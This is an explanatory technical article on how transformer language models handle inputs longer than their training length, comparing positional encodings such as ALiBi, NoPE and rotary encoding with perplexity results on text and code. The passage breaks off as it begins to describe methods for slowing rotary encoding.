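# Length extrapolation in language models and how it is measured for long code understanding

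## What does it mean for a model to read more than it was trained on?

Length extrapolation is a language model's ability to work on inputs longer than any it was trained on. Language models process text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. A model's training length is the number of tokens in the longest sequence it was trained on. Its context window is the maximum input length its developers say it supports, which may be many times the length used for most of its training.

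Length extrapolation matters because people want to give models texts longer than the sequences they were trained on, such as court files, the record of a long session with a software agent, or a code repository. Press, Smith and Lewis (2021), in *Train Short, Test Long*, defined extrapolation as a model's ability to "continue performing well" as the input grows past the number of tokens used in training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures*, add the condition "without further training". Getting a model to accept a longer input is usually trivial, but getting it to perform well on that input is harder.

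### Why a longer input still runs

Most large language models are transformers, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced for machine translation. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The operation that lets tokens affect one another is attention. In each layer the model multiplies every token's vector by three learned matrices, which gives the token a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key is a score for how much the second should count for the first. The model divides the scores by √dₖ, where dₖ is the number of entries in a key, and the softmax function turns all the scores for one query into positive weights that add up to one. The output for that token is the average of the values under those weights. With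 the queries, keys and values of n tokens stacked as the rows of Q, K and V, the whole operation is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

This formula works for any number of vectors n. The size of the learned matrices depends on the size of each vector, not on how many there are, so the same weights apply to ten tokens or a million. Only the table of scores QKᵀ grows with n. The rest of the layer processes each vector separately. Zhao, Feng and colleagues (2023) state formally in *Length Extrapolation of Transformers* that one fixed set of weights defines a function on sequences of any length.

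The formula also ignores order. Shuffling the input tokens shuffles the outputs in the same way and changes nothing else. A transformer therefore normally has a positional encoding, which represents where tokens are in the sequence, and this can reintroduce a length limit. If the encoding is a table with one learned vector per position, it has no vectors for positions past the training length. Most other encodings are formulas that return a value for any position. Vaswani and colleagues chose a formula partly because it might extrapolate, but Press and colleagues later found that it failed a few dozen tokens past the training length.

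A model may run on inputs longer than those it was trained on and still be useless at that length. Hu and colleagues trained a small transformer (345 million parameters) on sequences of 8K tokens, or roughly 8,000. On a test where the model must retrieve one fact hidden in a long input, the version with rotary encoding, a very common positional encoding, scored 100% at 8K and 0% at 16K.

### Why training sequences are short

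The obvious remedy is to train on longer sequences, and cost is the main obstacle. QKᵀ has n² entries. A sequence of 4,096 tokens needs about 17 million scores each time the model applies attention, while a sequence of 131,072 tokens, 32 times as long, needs about 17 billion, or 1,024 times as many. A developer who has a fixed stock of text can cut it into 32 short sequences where there might have been one long one, and pay a thirty-second of the price for attention. (The other parts of a transformer cost the same per token at any length, so the saving on the total is smaller.)

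Engineers have considerably reduced the computation that long contexts require. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model that compresses the stored keys and values and attends to a selection of them. At a context of a million tokens, it uses 27% as much computation per generated token as its predecessor. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that, with attention blocked between unrelated documents in the same training sequence, training at 131,072 tokens took about the same resources as training the previous version at 65,536.

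Long documents are also scarce. *The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) reports a median document length of 244 tokens in a web corpus and 77,297 in a corpus of books. The share of books in open training collections fell from about 15% in The Pile in 2020 to 0.2% in Dolma in 2024. Even the books that remain seldom fit in one training window. According to Freeburg, most pre-training still uses a window of 8,192 tokens, which splits *Moby-Dick* into 35 fragments.

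Even developers who look for long documents find too few of some kinds. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a pool of about 21 million documents sorted by length. The mathematics sources supplied only two documents in the 128K group and none in the longer groups, while code supplied almost none in the 4K and 8K groups after the developers packed the files. For Apertus 1.5, there were too few documents with images at 32K, 65K and 131K. Its developers filled part of the budget at every length with synthetic tasks, which they made by inserting questions and answers into long documents.

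### Extrapolating, extending, and using a window

A developer's claim that a model handles long inputs can mean any of three things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Direct extrapolation means giving the model longer inputs without changing its weights or positional encoding. Hu and colleagues tested this in the experiment where the score fell from 100% to 0%. Context extension means changing the positional encoding, or training further, so that the model handles longer inputs. Hu and colleagues also tested this, keeping the same weights but adjusting the rotary encoding with a method called YaRN. The score at 16K rose from 0% to 99%, and at 128K it was 44%. Reporting only that the model "was trained at 8K and scores 99% at 16K" would be misleading, because the unaltered model scores 0% at 16K.

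In the remaining case, the input is within the training length, and the only issue is how well the model uses it. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, gives a clear example. It describes two models that were trained at 4,096 tokens and then trained further on long documents in sequences of up to 163,840 tokens. On RULER, a suite of synthetic long-input tasks, one model then scored 84.48% at 4K and 60.14% at 128K, while the other fell from 77.01% to 39.01%. Both had trained on sequences longer than 128K, so none of this decline is a failure to extrapolate, although a graph of the scores would look much like one. *Context Scaling is No Free Lunch* (2026) cites earlier research that offers one explanation, which is that training may include too few distant pairs of tokens, so the model's nominal window overstates the length it can use. The same paper warns that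 extending the window can damage performance on short inputs. For the stronger Metis model the damage was slight, as its average over seven short tasks fell from 62.65 to 62.24.

Long context windows now mostly come from further training on longer sequences near the end of pre-training. DeepSeek-V4's training length rose from 4K tokens to 16K, 64K and then a million. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) also describes a million-token window, for which the developers used 0.9 trillion of about 12 trillion training tokens. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training at 4,096 tokens, then at 32K and 128K, and reports that changing the position encoding's settings and training at the new length gave better retrieval than rescaling positions alone. The million-token windows of 2026 therefore show that developers can raise the training length, but are weak evidence that transformers extrapolate.

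Some models combine these approaches, which makes them harder to label. *TuringLLM* (2026) reports training at 4K, 32K and 128K, then testing at 256K and 512K, which it calls "training-free positional extrapolation". This means the model was not trained at the two longer lengths, but its position encoding may have been adjusted. *Shuffle the Context* (2026) uses "length extrapolation" for tests in which YaRN has altered the encoding, which this report calls context extension. *EndPrompt* (2026) is also a borderline case. It extends a model's window from 8K to 64K by further training on short sequences only, with a few tokens appended whose position numbers are near 64K. The model therefore practises long distances without ever processing a long text. In the paper's comparison, it averaged 76.03 on RULER, against 69.23 for a model trained on full-length sequences, so at least some of what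 a model learns from long training seems to be about position rather than long documents.

Extrapolation is worth studying even if developers can train at a million tokens, partly because training on shorter sequences takes less time and memory. Press and colleagues trained a model of 1.3 billion parameters on 1,024-token sequences with an encoding designed for extrapolation. Tested on 2,048 tokens, it predicted text as well as a model trained at 2,048 with the older encoding, and its training was 11% faster and used 11% less memory. Some input will also be longer than any training window. In addition, researchers who compare new designs still tend to train at modest lengths and test beyond them. In *Kronecker Delta Rule for Long Context Linear Attention*, for example, Hartl, Zólyomi and colleagues (2026) trained 1.5-billion-parameter models at 8K and evaluated them at longer lengths. One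 of the designs that Hu and colleagues trained at 8K, which selects a limited number of relevant chunks for each query, kept at least 80% of its 8K score at 512K.

### Causal and bidirectional attention

In the formula above, every token can attend to every other. Vaswani and colleagues used this bidirectional attention in the half of their model that reads the source sentence. In the half that writes the translation, they added a causal mask, which lets each token attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The mask sets the score for every later token to minus infinity, which softmax turns into a weight of zero.

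The line of Python `return total / count if count else 0` has eight tokens if each word and symbol counts as one.

| Position | Token | Can attend to, with a causal mask | Can attend to, with bidirectional attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `return` | `return` | all eight tokens |
| 2 | `total` | `return total` | all eight tokens |
| 3 | `/` | `return total /` | all eight tokens |
| 4 | `count` | `return total / count` | all eight tokens |
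| 5 | `if` | `return total / count if` | all eight tokens |
| 6 | `count` | `return total / count if count` | all eight tokens |
| 7 | `else` | `return total / count if count else` | all eight tokens |
| 8 | `0` | all eight tokens | all eight tokens |

The `count` in position 4 is a divisor. With bidirectional attention, its vector can include information from the rest of the line, which guards against division by zero. A causal mask prevents this, so the model has to connect the divisor to the guard when it processes the later tokens. The causal mask leaves 36 of the line's 64 token pairs. In a causal sequence of length L, a token can attend to (L + 1)/2 tokens on average, and in a causal model trained at 4,096 tokens, only the last position can attend to the full length.

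The causal mask also provides some information about order, since each position can attend to a different number of tokens. Zhao and colleagues cite research suggesting that causal models can learn positions without positional encoding. Bidirectional attention lacks this information, so without an encoding it would treat the line as an unordered collection of tokens.

### Two ways to generate text

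An autoregressive model generates one token after another. It factors the probability of a text into a chain of next-token predictions:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

A causal mask suits next-token prediction. During training, the model uses the vector at position 3 of the example to predict `count` and the vector at position 4 to predict `if`. It can make all these predictions in one pass because no position has access to its own answer. Bidirectional attention would make the exercise pointless because, as *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) points out, each word could indirectly "see itself". The paper's bidirectional model, also called BERT, learns from a different task. The training procedure picks 15% of the tokens at random and replaces most of those with a special mask token, and the model has to restore the originals. BERT is good at analysing text but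 was not designed to write it.

Masked diffusion turns that task into a way of generating. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, used it for LLaDA, a model of 8 billion parameters with no causal mask. For each training sequence the procedure draws a masking rate t at random between 0 and 1, then masks each token independently with probability t. The model has to restore the masked tokens from what remains, and its loss is

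L = −E[ (1/t) · Σ log p(xᵢ | partly masked sequence) ]

where the sum runs over the masked positions and E is the average over sequences, rates and random masks. The factor 1/t makes up for the varying number of masked tokens. Because the rate varies, the model meets everything from a line with one gap to a line that is all gaps, and a model that can handle the whole range can write from nothing. This loss is an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood, the quantity that an autoregressive model computes exactly, which complicates comparisons between the two.

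To generate, LLaDA starts from the prompt followed by a row of masks and predicts every masked token at once. It then keeps some predictions and remasks the rest. When the masking rate drops from t to s, it remasks on average a share s/t of the predictions. Suppose it writes the eight-token line in four equal steps. At the first step the rate drops from 1 to 0.75, so LLaDA keeps two tokens and remasks six. At the second, s/t is two thirds, so it remasks four of the six new predictions. Two more steps fill the line. In theory LLaDA should choose the tokens to remask at random, but Nie and colleagues found it effective to remask the ones with the lowest confidence. The model might settle `return` and `else` early and the divisor last, when the tokens on both sides of it are already in place.

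LLaDA's procedure takes a lot of computation on long inputs because each newly filled token can change the vectors of all the others, including those in the prompt, and the original design recomputes everything at each step. A causal model can avoid this recomputation by storing the keys and values of earlier tokens, which never change, and reusing them for each new token.

Many newer diffusion language models generate text in blocks. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues, 2026) describes how such a model writes blocks from left to right, uses diffusion only within each block, and stores the keys and values of finished blocks. Google's Gemma Diffusion uses blocks of 256 tokens and starts from random tokens, whereas LLaDA starts from masks. NVIDIA's Nemotron Diffusion uses blocks of 16. Finished blocks in these models do not attend to later ones,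 so diffusion models differ in which tokens can attend to which. The fully bidirectional models are the cleaner test of whether direction matters, but they have short training lengths. LLaDA was trained from scratch at 4,096 tokens, and its successor iLLaDA at 8,192 (*Improved Large Language Diffusion Models*; Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026). A source file of 10,000 tokens is longer than any sequence either model saw in training.

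## Which positional encodings carry beyond the training length?

A transformer with neither a mask nor a positional encoding cannot distinguish `total / count` from `count / total`. The attention score between two tokens depends only on their vectors, and a weighted sum of values does not depend on the order of its terms. The vector for `count` is therefore the same whether `count` is the divisor or the dividend. Later layers start from identical vectors, so they cannot recover the difference.

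Positional encodings give a model information about token order. An absolute encoding represents each position by its own vector, which the model usually adds to the token's vector before the first layer. A relative encoding changes the attention scores according to the distance between two tokens, usually in every layer. How well a relative encoding works on longer inputs depends heavily on how it handles distances not seen in training. Zhao and colleagues report a common belief that relative encodings should be more robust on longer inputs because they have no maximum position. This is only partly right, since a distance of 5,000 tokens is as new to a model trained at 1,024 as position 5,000 is.

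### Absolute encodings

The simplest absolute encoding, used in BERT and GPT-3, is a table of learned vectors that ends at the training length. Adding rows for later positions does not help by itself, because training never adjusts them. Han, Chai and Wang (2026) prove a version of this for a simplified model in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*. The training data do not determine the new rows, so they need not behave like the old ones.

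The original transformer used a formula instead. For position m, the entries of a d-dimensional position vector come in pairs:

p(m, 2i) = sin(m / 10000^(2i/d))

p(m, 2i+1) = cos(m / 10000^(2i/d))

Each sine and cosine pair in a sinusoidal encoding repeats at a fixed interval, from about 6 tokens for the fastest pair to nearly 63,000 for the slowest. The formula gives a vector for any position, but a model trained at 512 tokens has not been trained on the vectors after the 512th. In *Dissecting Transformer Length Extrapolation via The Lens of Receptive Field Analysis*, Chi, Rudnicky and colleagues (2022) measured how strongly each input token influenced a model's prediction of token 2,048. The influence jumped at the 512th token when the training length was 512, and at the 128th when it was 128. They concluded that the models had overfitted to the position vectors they were trained on.

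Shifting all the position numbers in a training sequence by the same random amount discourages the model from relying on absolute positions. Zhao and colleagues judge that this has limited benefits for extrapolation.

### Biases that depend on distance

A transformer layer runs attention several times in parallel, with separate query, key and value matrices for each run. Each of these runs is a head. Several relative encodings leave the token vectors alone and add a number, or bias, to every score in a head:

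score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ + b(i − j)

In the T5 family of models, the bias b is a learned number that the model looks up by distance. Each short distance has its own bucket, while longer distances share buckets that widen as the distance grows. T5 has 32 buckets, and the last covers every distance over 128 tokens. A distance of 5,000 therefore gets the same bias as a distance of 200, which occurred in training. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues, 2023) plots the learned biases of a 3-billion-parameter T5 model. Some attention heads effectively masked distant tokens, while others still attended to them.

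Press and colleagues designed ALiBi, short for "attention with linear biases", specifically for extrapolation. It has no learned positional numbers at all. Each head subtracts a penalty that grows in proportion to distance:

score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √dₖ − m(i − j)

The slope m is fixed before training and differs between heads. With eight heads, the slopes are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on down to 1/256. More heads give more slopes in between, but the smallest is always 1/256.

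| Slope | Penalty at distance 16 | Penalty at distance 256 | Penalty at distance 2,048 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 8 | 128 | 1,024 |
| 1/16 | 1 | 16 | 128 |
| 1/256 | 0.06 | 1 | 8 |

Softmax exponentiates the scores, so subtracting 8 from a token's score divides its weight by about 3,000 relative to an equally relevant token with no penalty. The steepest head subtracts 8 at a distance of 16 tokens, and the gentlest at 2,048. Press and colleagues chose these slopes after trying about ten sets by hand. When they let the model learn the slopes, it did not extrapolate well.

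They compared the encodings by perplexity, which is the exponential of a model's average surprise per token. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The models in the following table have about 247 million parameters and learned from Wikipedia articles in sequences of 512 tokens. They differ only in their positional encoding. (Rotary encoding, which rotates queries and keys, is the subject of the next section.)

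| Input length | Sinusoidal | Rotary | T5 bias | ALiBi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 20.05 | 20.07 | 19.65 | 19.73 |
| 712 | 24.86 | 19.79 | 19.10 | 19.14 |
| 1,112 | 50.36 | 22.01 | 18.77 | 18.68 |
| 2,512 | 132.41 | 31.58 | 20.41 | 18.41 |
| 12,512 | 373.17 | 69.70 | 64.94 | 18.31 |

With T5's bias, performance kept improving up to about twice the training length, but the bias roughly halved training speed in this implementation, which cancelled the benefit of training on short sequences. ALiBi added almost no overhead, and its performance never deteriorated as sequences got longer.

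The 1.3-billion-parameter ALiBi model that Press and colleagues trained at 1,024 tokens reached a perplexity of 8.92 on inputs of 2,048 tokens. A sinusoidal model trained at 2,048 tokens performed about the same, reaching 9.01 after the same number of training hours and 8.83 after the same number of steps, which took longer. A sinusoidal model trained at 1,024 tokens scored 48.85 on the longer inputs. This was strong evidence in 2021 that the choice of encoding could determine whether a model still worked on inputs longer than those it was trained on, and the developers of the large open model BLOOM adopted ALiBi the following year.

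### Does ALiBi use the extra text?

Longer test segments can lower the average perplexity even if the model makes no use of distant text. In an appendix, Press and colleagues traced most of the improvement to their scoring method, which cut the test text into segments and scored each one separately. The first tokens of a segment are hard to predict because they have little text before them, and they make up a smaller share of a longer segment. With segments of 1,000 tokens, 10% of the predictions have at most 100 tokens of context, and with segments of 2,000 only 5% do.

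To remove this effect, Press and colleagues moved the segment along one token at a time, so that every prediction had as much context as the input length allowed. The ALiBi model trained at 512 tokens then scored 17.98 at 512 tokens and 18.30 at 3,072, so the improvement disappeared. They concluded that ALiBi might not be using contexts longer than the ones it was trained on. It still degraded far less than the sinusoidal model, which went from 18.35 to 360.12.

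Chi and colleagues object more generally that ALiBi behaves much like windowed attention, in which each token can attend only to a fixed number of the most recent tokens. They trained 12-layer models at 512 tokens, then measured perplexity on the same final tokens of scientific papers while varying how much text came before. Ordinary ALiBi had a perplexity of 5.57 with 512 tokens, 5.64 with 1,024, and 5.95 with either 4,096 or 8,192. They count this rise as a failure to extrapolate. Perplexity did not change between 4,096 and 8,192 tokens, as one would expect if the most distant tokens had no effect.

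Chi and colleagues also varied the slopes, and perplexity was stable only in the settings that kept attention narrow. When every head had a slope of 1/4, perplexity was stable but poor, at 7.08 for long inputs. When every head had the gentlest slope, 1/256, it rose from 5.70 at 512 tokens to 96.0 at 4,096. The pattern was the same with an actual attention window. Perplexity stayed near 7.0 at every length with a window of 100 tokens, but rose from 6.04 at 512 tokens to 202 at 4,096 with a window of 320.

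A model with a narrow attention window can still use tokens outside it, because each layer can pass information further along. With R layers and a window of w tokens, a prediction can draw on up to wR tokens. Twelve layers with a window of 40 reach at most 480 tokens, which is less than the training length of 512, so such a model never draws on more tokens than it could in training, however long the input. A window of 100 could in theory reach 1,200 tokens, but Chi and colleagues found that more than 99% of the measured influence came from the last 512. Ordinary ALiBi drew on somewhat more than the last 512 tokens, although most of the influence came from within them.

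Qin, Zhong and Deng (2023), in *Exploring Transformer Extrapolation*, turned the comparison with windows into a mathematical condition. If b(t) is the bias at distance t, the condition is that the series

exp(b(0)) + exp(b(1)) + exp(b(2)) + …

converges to a finite sum. The argument runs as follows. A token's attention weight is proportional to exp(content score) times exp(b(t)). If queries and keys have bounded length, the content factor is bounded as well, so the combined weight of all tokens beyond some distance is at most a constant times the tail of the series. The tail of a convergent series shrinks to zero. Removing the distant tokens can change the output by no more than their share of the weight times twice the largest value vector, so for a wide enough window the change is as small as one likes, however long the input is.

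ALiBi meets the condition because its terms form a geometric series with a finite sum. If all content scores are equal, the steepest of the eight heads has 99% of its weight on the nearest 10 tokens, and the gentlest has 99% on the nearest 1,179. T5's bias does not meet the condition because it is constant past 128 tokens, so every further token adds the same amount and the sum grows without limit. This fits the rise in T5's perplexity in the table above.

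Qin and colleagues tested the condition with encodings that meet it and encodings that don't. They trained models at 512 tokens and tested them at up to 9,216. An encoding with terms 1/t², whose sum converges, stayed stable. Two with terms 1/t and 1/(t ln t), whose sums diverge very slowly, deteriorated fast. On code from GitHub, ALiBi's perplexity fell from 2.25 to 2.05, while the sinusoidal encoding's rose from 2.29 to 143.17. The proof shows only that convergence is enough for stability. The two failures suggest that it may also be necessary, but do not prove it.

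Qin and colleagues' definition of extrapolation requires only that perplexity stay close to its value at the training length, so a model that discards everything outside a window easily meets it. Their condition guarantees that sufficiently distant tokens have almost no effect, which is a problem for long source files. If a program calls a function 10,000 tokens after defining it, the ALiBi head with the smallest distance penalty subtracts 39 from the score for the definition. The definition's content score would have to be about 39 higher than a nearby token's to compete.

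*A Length-Extrapolatable Transformer* (Sun, Dong and colleagues, 2022) introduces xPos, a milder approach that adds a decay to rotary encoding. Under plain rotary encoding, the expected score at distance n follows a sum of cosines, cos(nθᵢ), one for each rotation speed θᵢ. This sum oscillates, so a token 900 places back may score higher than one 800 places back for reasons unrelated to its content. xPos multiplies each cosine by ζᵢⁿ, where ζᵢ is between 0 and 1 and is smaller for faster rotations. The fast rotations, which cause most of the oscillation, fade with distance, while the slow ones remain.

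Sun and colleagues trained models at 1,024 tokens and tested them on scientific papers, with and without blockwise causal attention. This method divides the input into blocks of 512 tokens and lets each token attend only to its own block and the one before.

| Encoding | 1,024 tokens | 2,048 | 4,096 | 2,048 with blocks | 4,096 with blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotary | 25.52 | 73.60 | 294.45 | 25.57 | 25.65 |
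| ALiBi | 24.99 | 23.14 | 24.26 | 24.60 | 25.37 |
| xPos | 23.31 | 22.56 | 28.43 | 21.60 | 20.73 |

The best score in the table, 20.73, depends on blockwise attention, which stops tokens from attending to each other across distances greater than the training length. The encoding therefore does not have to extrapolate. Without blockwise attention, xPos was worse at 4,096 tokens than at 1,024, and worse than ALiBi. Plain rotary encoding also worked beyond the training length once blockwise attention was added.

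### No positional encoding

A causal model can work without any positional encoding (NoPE). Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that the causal mask is enough to recover positions. If every sequence begins with a special start token, one head in the first layer can attend equally to all tokens up to the current position, with a value of 1 for the start token and 0 for the others. At position t, the head averages over t tokens and outputs 1/t, from which the rest of the layer can compute t. A later layer can then form the query (1, −t) at position t and the key (i, 1) at position i. Their dot product is i − t, which is ALiBi's penalty with a slope of 1.

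The construction fails under bidirectional attention because every position in an eight-token sequence would average over all eight tokens and get the same value, 1/8. *Position Encoding with Random Float Sampling Enhances Length Generalization of Transformers* (2026) therefore limits the case for NoPE to causal models. A later section covers encodings for bidirectional encoders. Even in a causal model, the proof shows only that suitable weights exist, and training may not find them. The signal also weakens at later positions, with the values at positions 1,000 and 1,001 differing by about one millionth.

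Kazemnejad and colleagues tested NoPE against four encodings on ten small tasks, including copying, reversing, addition, sorting and following chains of variable assignments. They trained a separate model of about 107 million parameters for each task. In most tasks, the training examples were up to 20 items long, counted in units such as words or digits, and the test examples up to 40. Nearly all the models were close to perfect at the trained lengths. Beyond them, NoPE ranked best overall, with T5's bias close behind, ALiBi in the middle, and rotary and sinusoidal encodings at the bottom. NoPE's attention patterns were most like those of T5's bias, with heads attending to both nearby and distant tokens, whereas ALiBi strongly favoured nearby ones. ALiBi's mediocre ranking is further evidence for the window objection, because the tasks needed distant tokens and this weakness had not shown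 up in its good perplexity on ordinary text.

The comparison may have been unfair to absolute encodings. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) points out that Kazemnejad and colleagues trained their sinusoidal models only on early positions, so the later position vectors were new at test time. When training covers all the positions, the paper finds absolute encodings more powerful than NoPE, both in theory and in experiments. This is a fair criticism of the ranking, but it concerns an easier problem, because a model already trained on every position vector it will need has to extrapolate to longer tasks but not to new positions.

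Han and colleagues offer an explanation for why the result depends so much on the task. They study one attention head that must find its target by position alone, and ask whether weights that work at a short length still work at a longer one. If the target is the previous token, its distance is fixed, and suitable relative encodings carry over to any length. Absolute encodings suit a head that attends to the first token, since that token's position is fixed. When a model copies the first half of a sequence into the second, the distance to the target is half the sequence length, so it grows with the input. Han and colleagues prove that no relative encoding in a broad class can carry this pattern over to longer lengths.

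They also show that a single ALiBi head cannot pick out even the previous token by position. Its penalty is linear in distance, so the highest score always goes to the current token or the first one. In 2,625 measurements on trained models, their calculation separated the combinations of encoding and task that generalised from those that did not. But they stress that real models have many heads and layers and can also find targets by content. Some of their ALiBi models learned to attend to the previous token this way. A model matching a function call to its definition would also have to rely mainly on content, because the two can be any distance apart.

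### NoPE on code and at larger scale

Kazemnejad and colleagues also trained three models of 1.3 billion parameters on source code, mostly Python, Java and JavaScript, in sequences of 1,024 tokens. They chose code because the position of each element matters to its meaning. They then measured perplexity on the last 200 tokens, at most, of held-out source files while varying how much of the file came before. For files of 3,500 to 3,750 tokens the results were:

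| Context | NoPE | ALiBi | Rotary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 3.07 | 3.05 | 3.02 |
| 1,024 | 2.89 | 2.95 | 2.84 |
| 1,400 | 2.82 | 3.11 | 169.45 |
| 1,600 | 3.81 | 4.85 | 604.44 |
| 1,800 | 30.84 | 15.69 | 771.34 |
| 2,560 | 473.12 | 156.85 | 888.63 |

NoPE extrapolated slightly on code, making some use of the extra context up to 1,400 tokens. Kazemnejad and colleagues say NoPE and ALiBi generalise up to 1,800 tokens, but this is generous, as both had clearly deteriorated by that length.

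The ALiBi column is surprising because Press and colleagues had found ALiBi stable at more than ten times its training length, and Qin and colleagues found the same on GitHub code. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that their models were inefficient at capturing long dependencies. This would explain why perplexity might stay flat as the text gets longer, but not why it became 50 times worse than the same model achieved with less text. The models differ in size, training data and evaluation method, but none of these differences obviously explains the gap. At the least, ALiBi's stability on code is less certain than we would expect from its design.

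Other experiments found similar results for NoPE. *Length Generalization of Causal Transformers without Position Encoding* (2024) describes a NoPE language model trained on about 100 billion tokens in sequences of 2,048. It performed about as well as a rotary model within that length and deteriorated beyond it, though less than the rotary model did. Hu and colleagues found a sharp drop in retrieval at 32K in one of their NoPE models, which they attribute to overfitting to the training window, a problem covered in a later section.

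A longer input contains positions the model has not seen in training, and it may also require the model to connect tokens that are further apart than any it had to connect in training. Nevermann and Gros (2026), in *Distance generalization in transformers*, isolate the second effect by keeping the context at 256 tokens and changing only the distance between the tokens to be connected. Their models had to reproduce ten tokens after a delay filled with random tokens. The delay was between 15 and 25 tokens in training, and could be shorter or much longer in testing.

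All the models performed well at the trained delays. Outside that range, NoPE was the most accurate, followed by ALiBi and then rotary encoding. The context was no longer than in training, so unfamiliar positions cannot explain these failures. The models had processed tokens 100 places apart many times, but training had never required them to copy across that distance. Training on a wider range of delays helped, though less than proportionally. A model may therefore fail on long inputs at distances well within its training length if its training text seldom required connections that long.

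Nevermann and Gros's results are limited because the tasks are synthetic and the paper shows the best of five training runs for each setting, although they report only minor differences between runs. Their main models have eight layers. In smaller models, NoPE broke down and sometimes failed to learn the copying task even at the trained delays, while the explicit encodings were much more stable. Still, rotary encoding, which most large language models use, came last in these tests and did poorly in both experiments by Kazemnejad and colleagues.

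## Why does rotary encoding break at greater lengths, and how can it be stretched?

Jianlin Su and colleagues proposed rotary encoding, or RoPE, in 2021. It rotates each query and key by an angle proportional to the token's position, rather than adding anything to the token vectors or the attention scores. Most models that use it fail on inputs much longer than their training length because some of the rotations reach angles that never occurred in training. Most remedies slow those rotations.

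### How rotation encodes distance

Suppose that queries and keys had only two entries each, so that each was an arrow in a plane. The query has length |q| and points in direction α, and the key has length |k| and points in direction β. Rotary encoding turns the query at position i by iθ and the key at position j by jθ, where θ is a fixed angle. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so after the rotation it is

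|q| |k| cos(α − β + (i − j)θ)

The score depends on the positions only through their difference, i − j. Moving both tokens 1,000 places along turns both arrows by the same extra angle, so the angle between them doesn't change. In `return total / count if count else 0`, the two `count` tokens are two places apart, so rotation affects their score in the same way at the top of a file as 3,000 tokens into it.

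Real queries and keys have many entries. If they have d entries, the encoding splits them into d/2 pairs and rotates each pair at its own speed. Karypis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *LeRoPE*, show that the result still depends only on distance, because the dot product is a sum over the pairs:

Σ |qₙ| |kₙ| cos(φₙ + (i − j)θₙ), where θₙ = base^(−2n/d)

Here n runs from 0 to d/2 − 1, and φₙ is the angle between the query and the key in pair n before rotation. The constant called "base" is the rotary base, commonly 10,000. Pair 0 turns by one radian per token, or about 57°, and each later pair is slower than the one before by the same ratio. Pair n completes a full turn, and starts to repeat itself, after

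Tₙ = 2π · base^(2n/d) tokens

The fast pairs help a head distinguish close neighbours, such as the previous token from the one before it. The slowest pairs barely turn within the training length, so a query and a key that match in content still match in those pairs when they are thousands of tokens apart. Karypis and colleagues cite earlier research that found trained models use the slowest pairs mainly for content.

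### Angles that never occur in training

Llama 2, an open model family Meta released in 2023, has a rotary base of 10,000 and a training length of 4,096 tokens. Its heads have d = 128, so each has 64 pairs, numbered 0 to 63.

| Pair | Tokens per full turn | Turns in 4,096 tokens | Turns in 8,192 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.3 | 652 | 1,304 |
| 16 | 63 | 65 | 130 |
| 32 | 628 | 6.5 | 13 |
| 45 | 4,080 | 1.004 | 2.01 |
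| 46 | 4,712 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 63 | 54,410 | 0.075 | 0.15 |

Pairs 0 to 45 complete at least one turn within the training length, so on a longer input they only repeat angles the model has already been trained on. The 18 slowest pairs, 46 to 63, do not complete a turn in training. Pair 63 turns by at most 27° in training but by up to 54° on an input of 8,192 tokens, and training did not determine how the model should behave between those two angles.

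Liu, Yan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws of RoPE-based Extrapolation*, use the term "critical dimension" for the number of entries in the pairs that complete a turn. For a model with training length L and a base of 10,000, it is

2 · ⌈(d/2) · log₁₀₀₀₀(L/2π)⌉

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. For Llama 2 this is 2 · ⌈45.03⌉, or 92 of the 128 entries. The cut-off is a convention to some extent, since pair 46 already covers 87% of a circle in training while pair 63 covers less than 8%.

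Liu and colleagues tested whether the last 36 entries cause the failure. In models fine-tuned (trained further) with larger bases, they measured how much each group of entries contributed to the attention scores. The contribution of the first 92 stayed fairly stable with distance, while that of the last 36 changed sharply at about the length where perplexity rose. When they capped the position numbers used for the last 36 entries at 4,096, the scores varied much less and the model extrapolated better. When they deleted those entries and fine-tuned the model at its original length, it extrapolated past 20,000 tokens. These two interventions are better evidence than the correlation because they changed only the last 36 entries.

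Karypis and colleagues describe a more extreme case of a model adapting to its training length. They let models learn the rotation speeds during training, using one multiplier per pair. The models had 52 million to 2.5 billion parameters and were trained at 2,048 tokens. Most of the slow pairs almost stopped rotating, and one pair came to dominate, with a period of about 2.2 times the training length. Within the training length, this pair turns less than half a circle and lowers the scores of distant tokens. At greater distances, its contribution changes sign and raises their scores. These models were slightly better than ordinary rotary models within 2,048 tokens but deteriorated more sharply beyond it. Slowing only the dominant pair prevented the sharp rise in perplexity. Training on Python code also produced a dominant pair, with a period of 5,250 tokens.

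### Slowing the rotations

The main remedies all change the rotation speeds so that the slow pairs stay within the angles seen in training. They differ in how they treat the fast pairs. Suppose Llama 2 has to process 8,192 tokens, twice its training length, so the scale factor s is 2.

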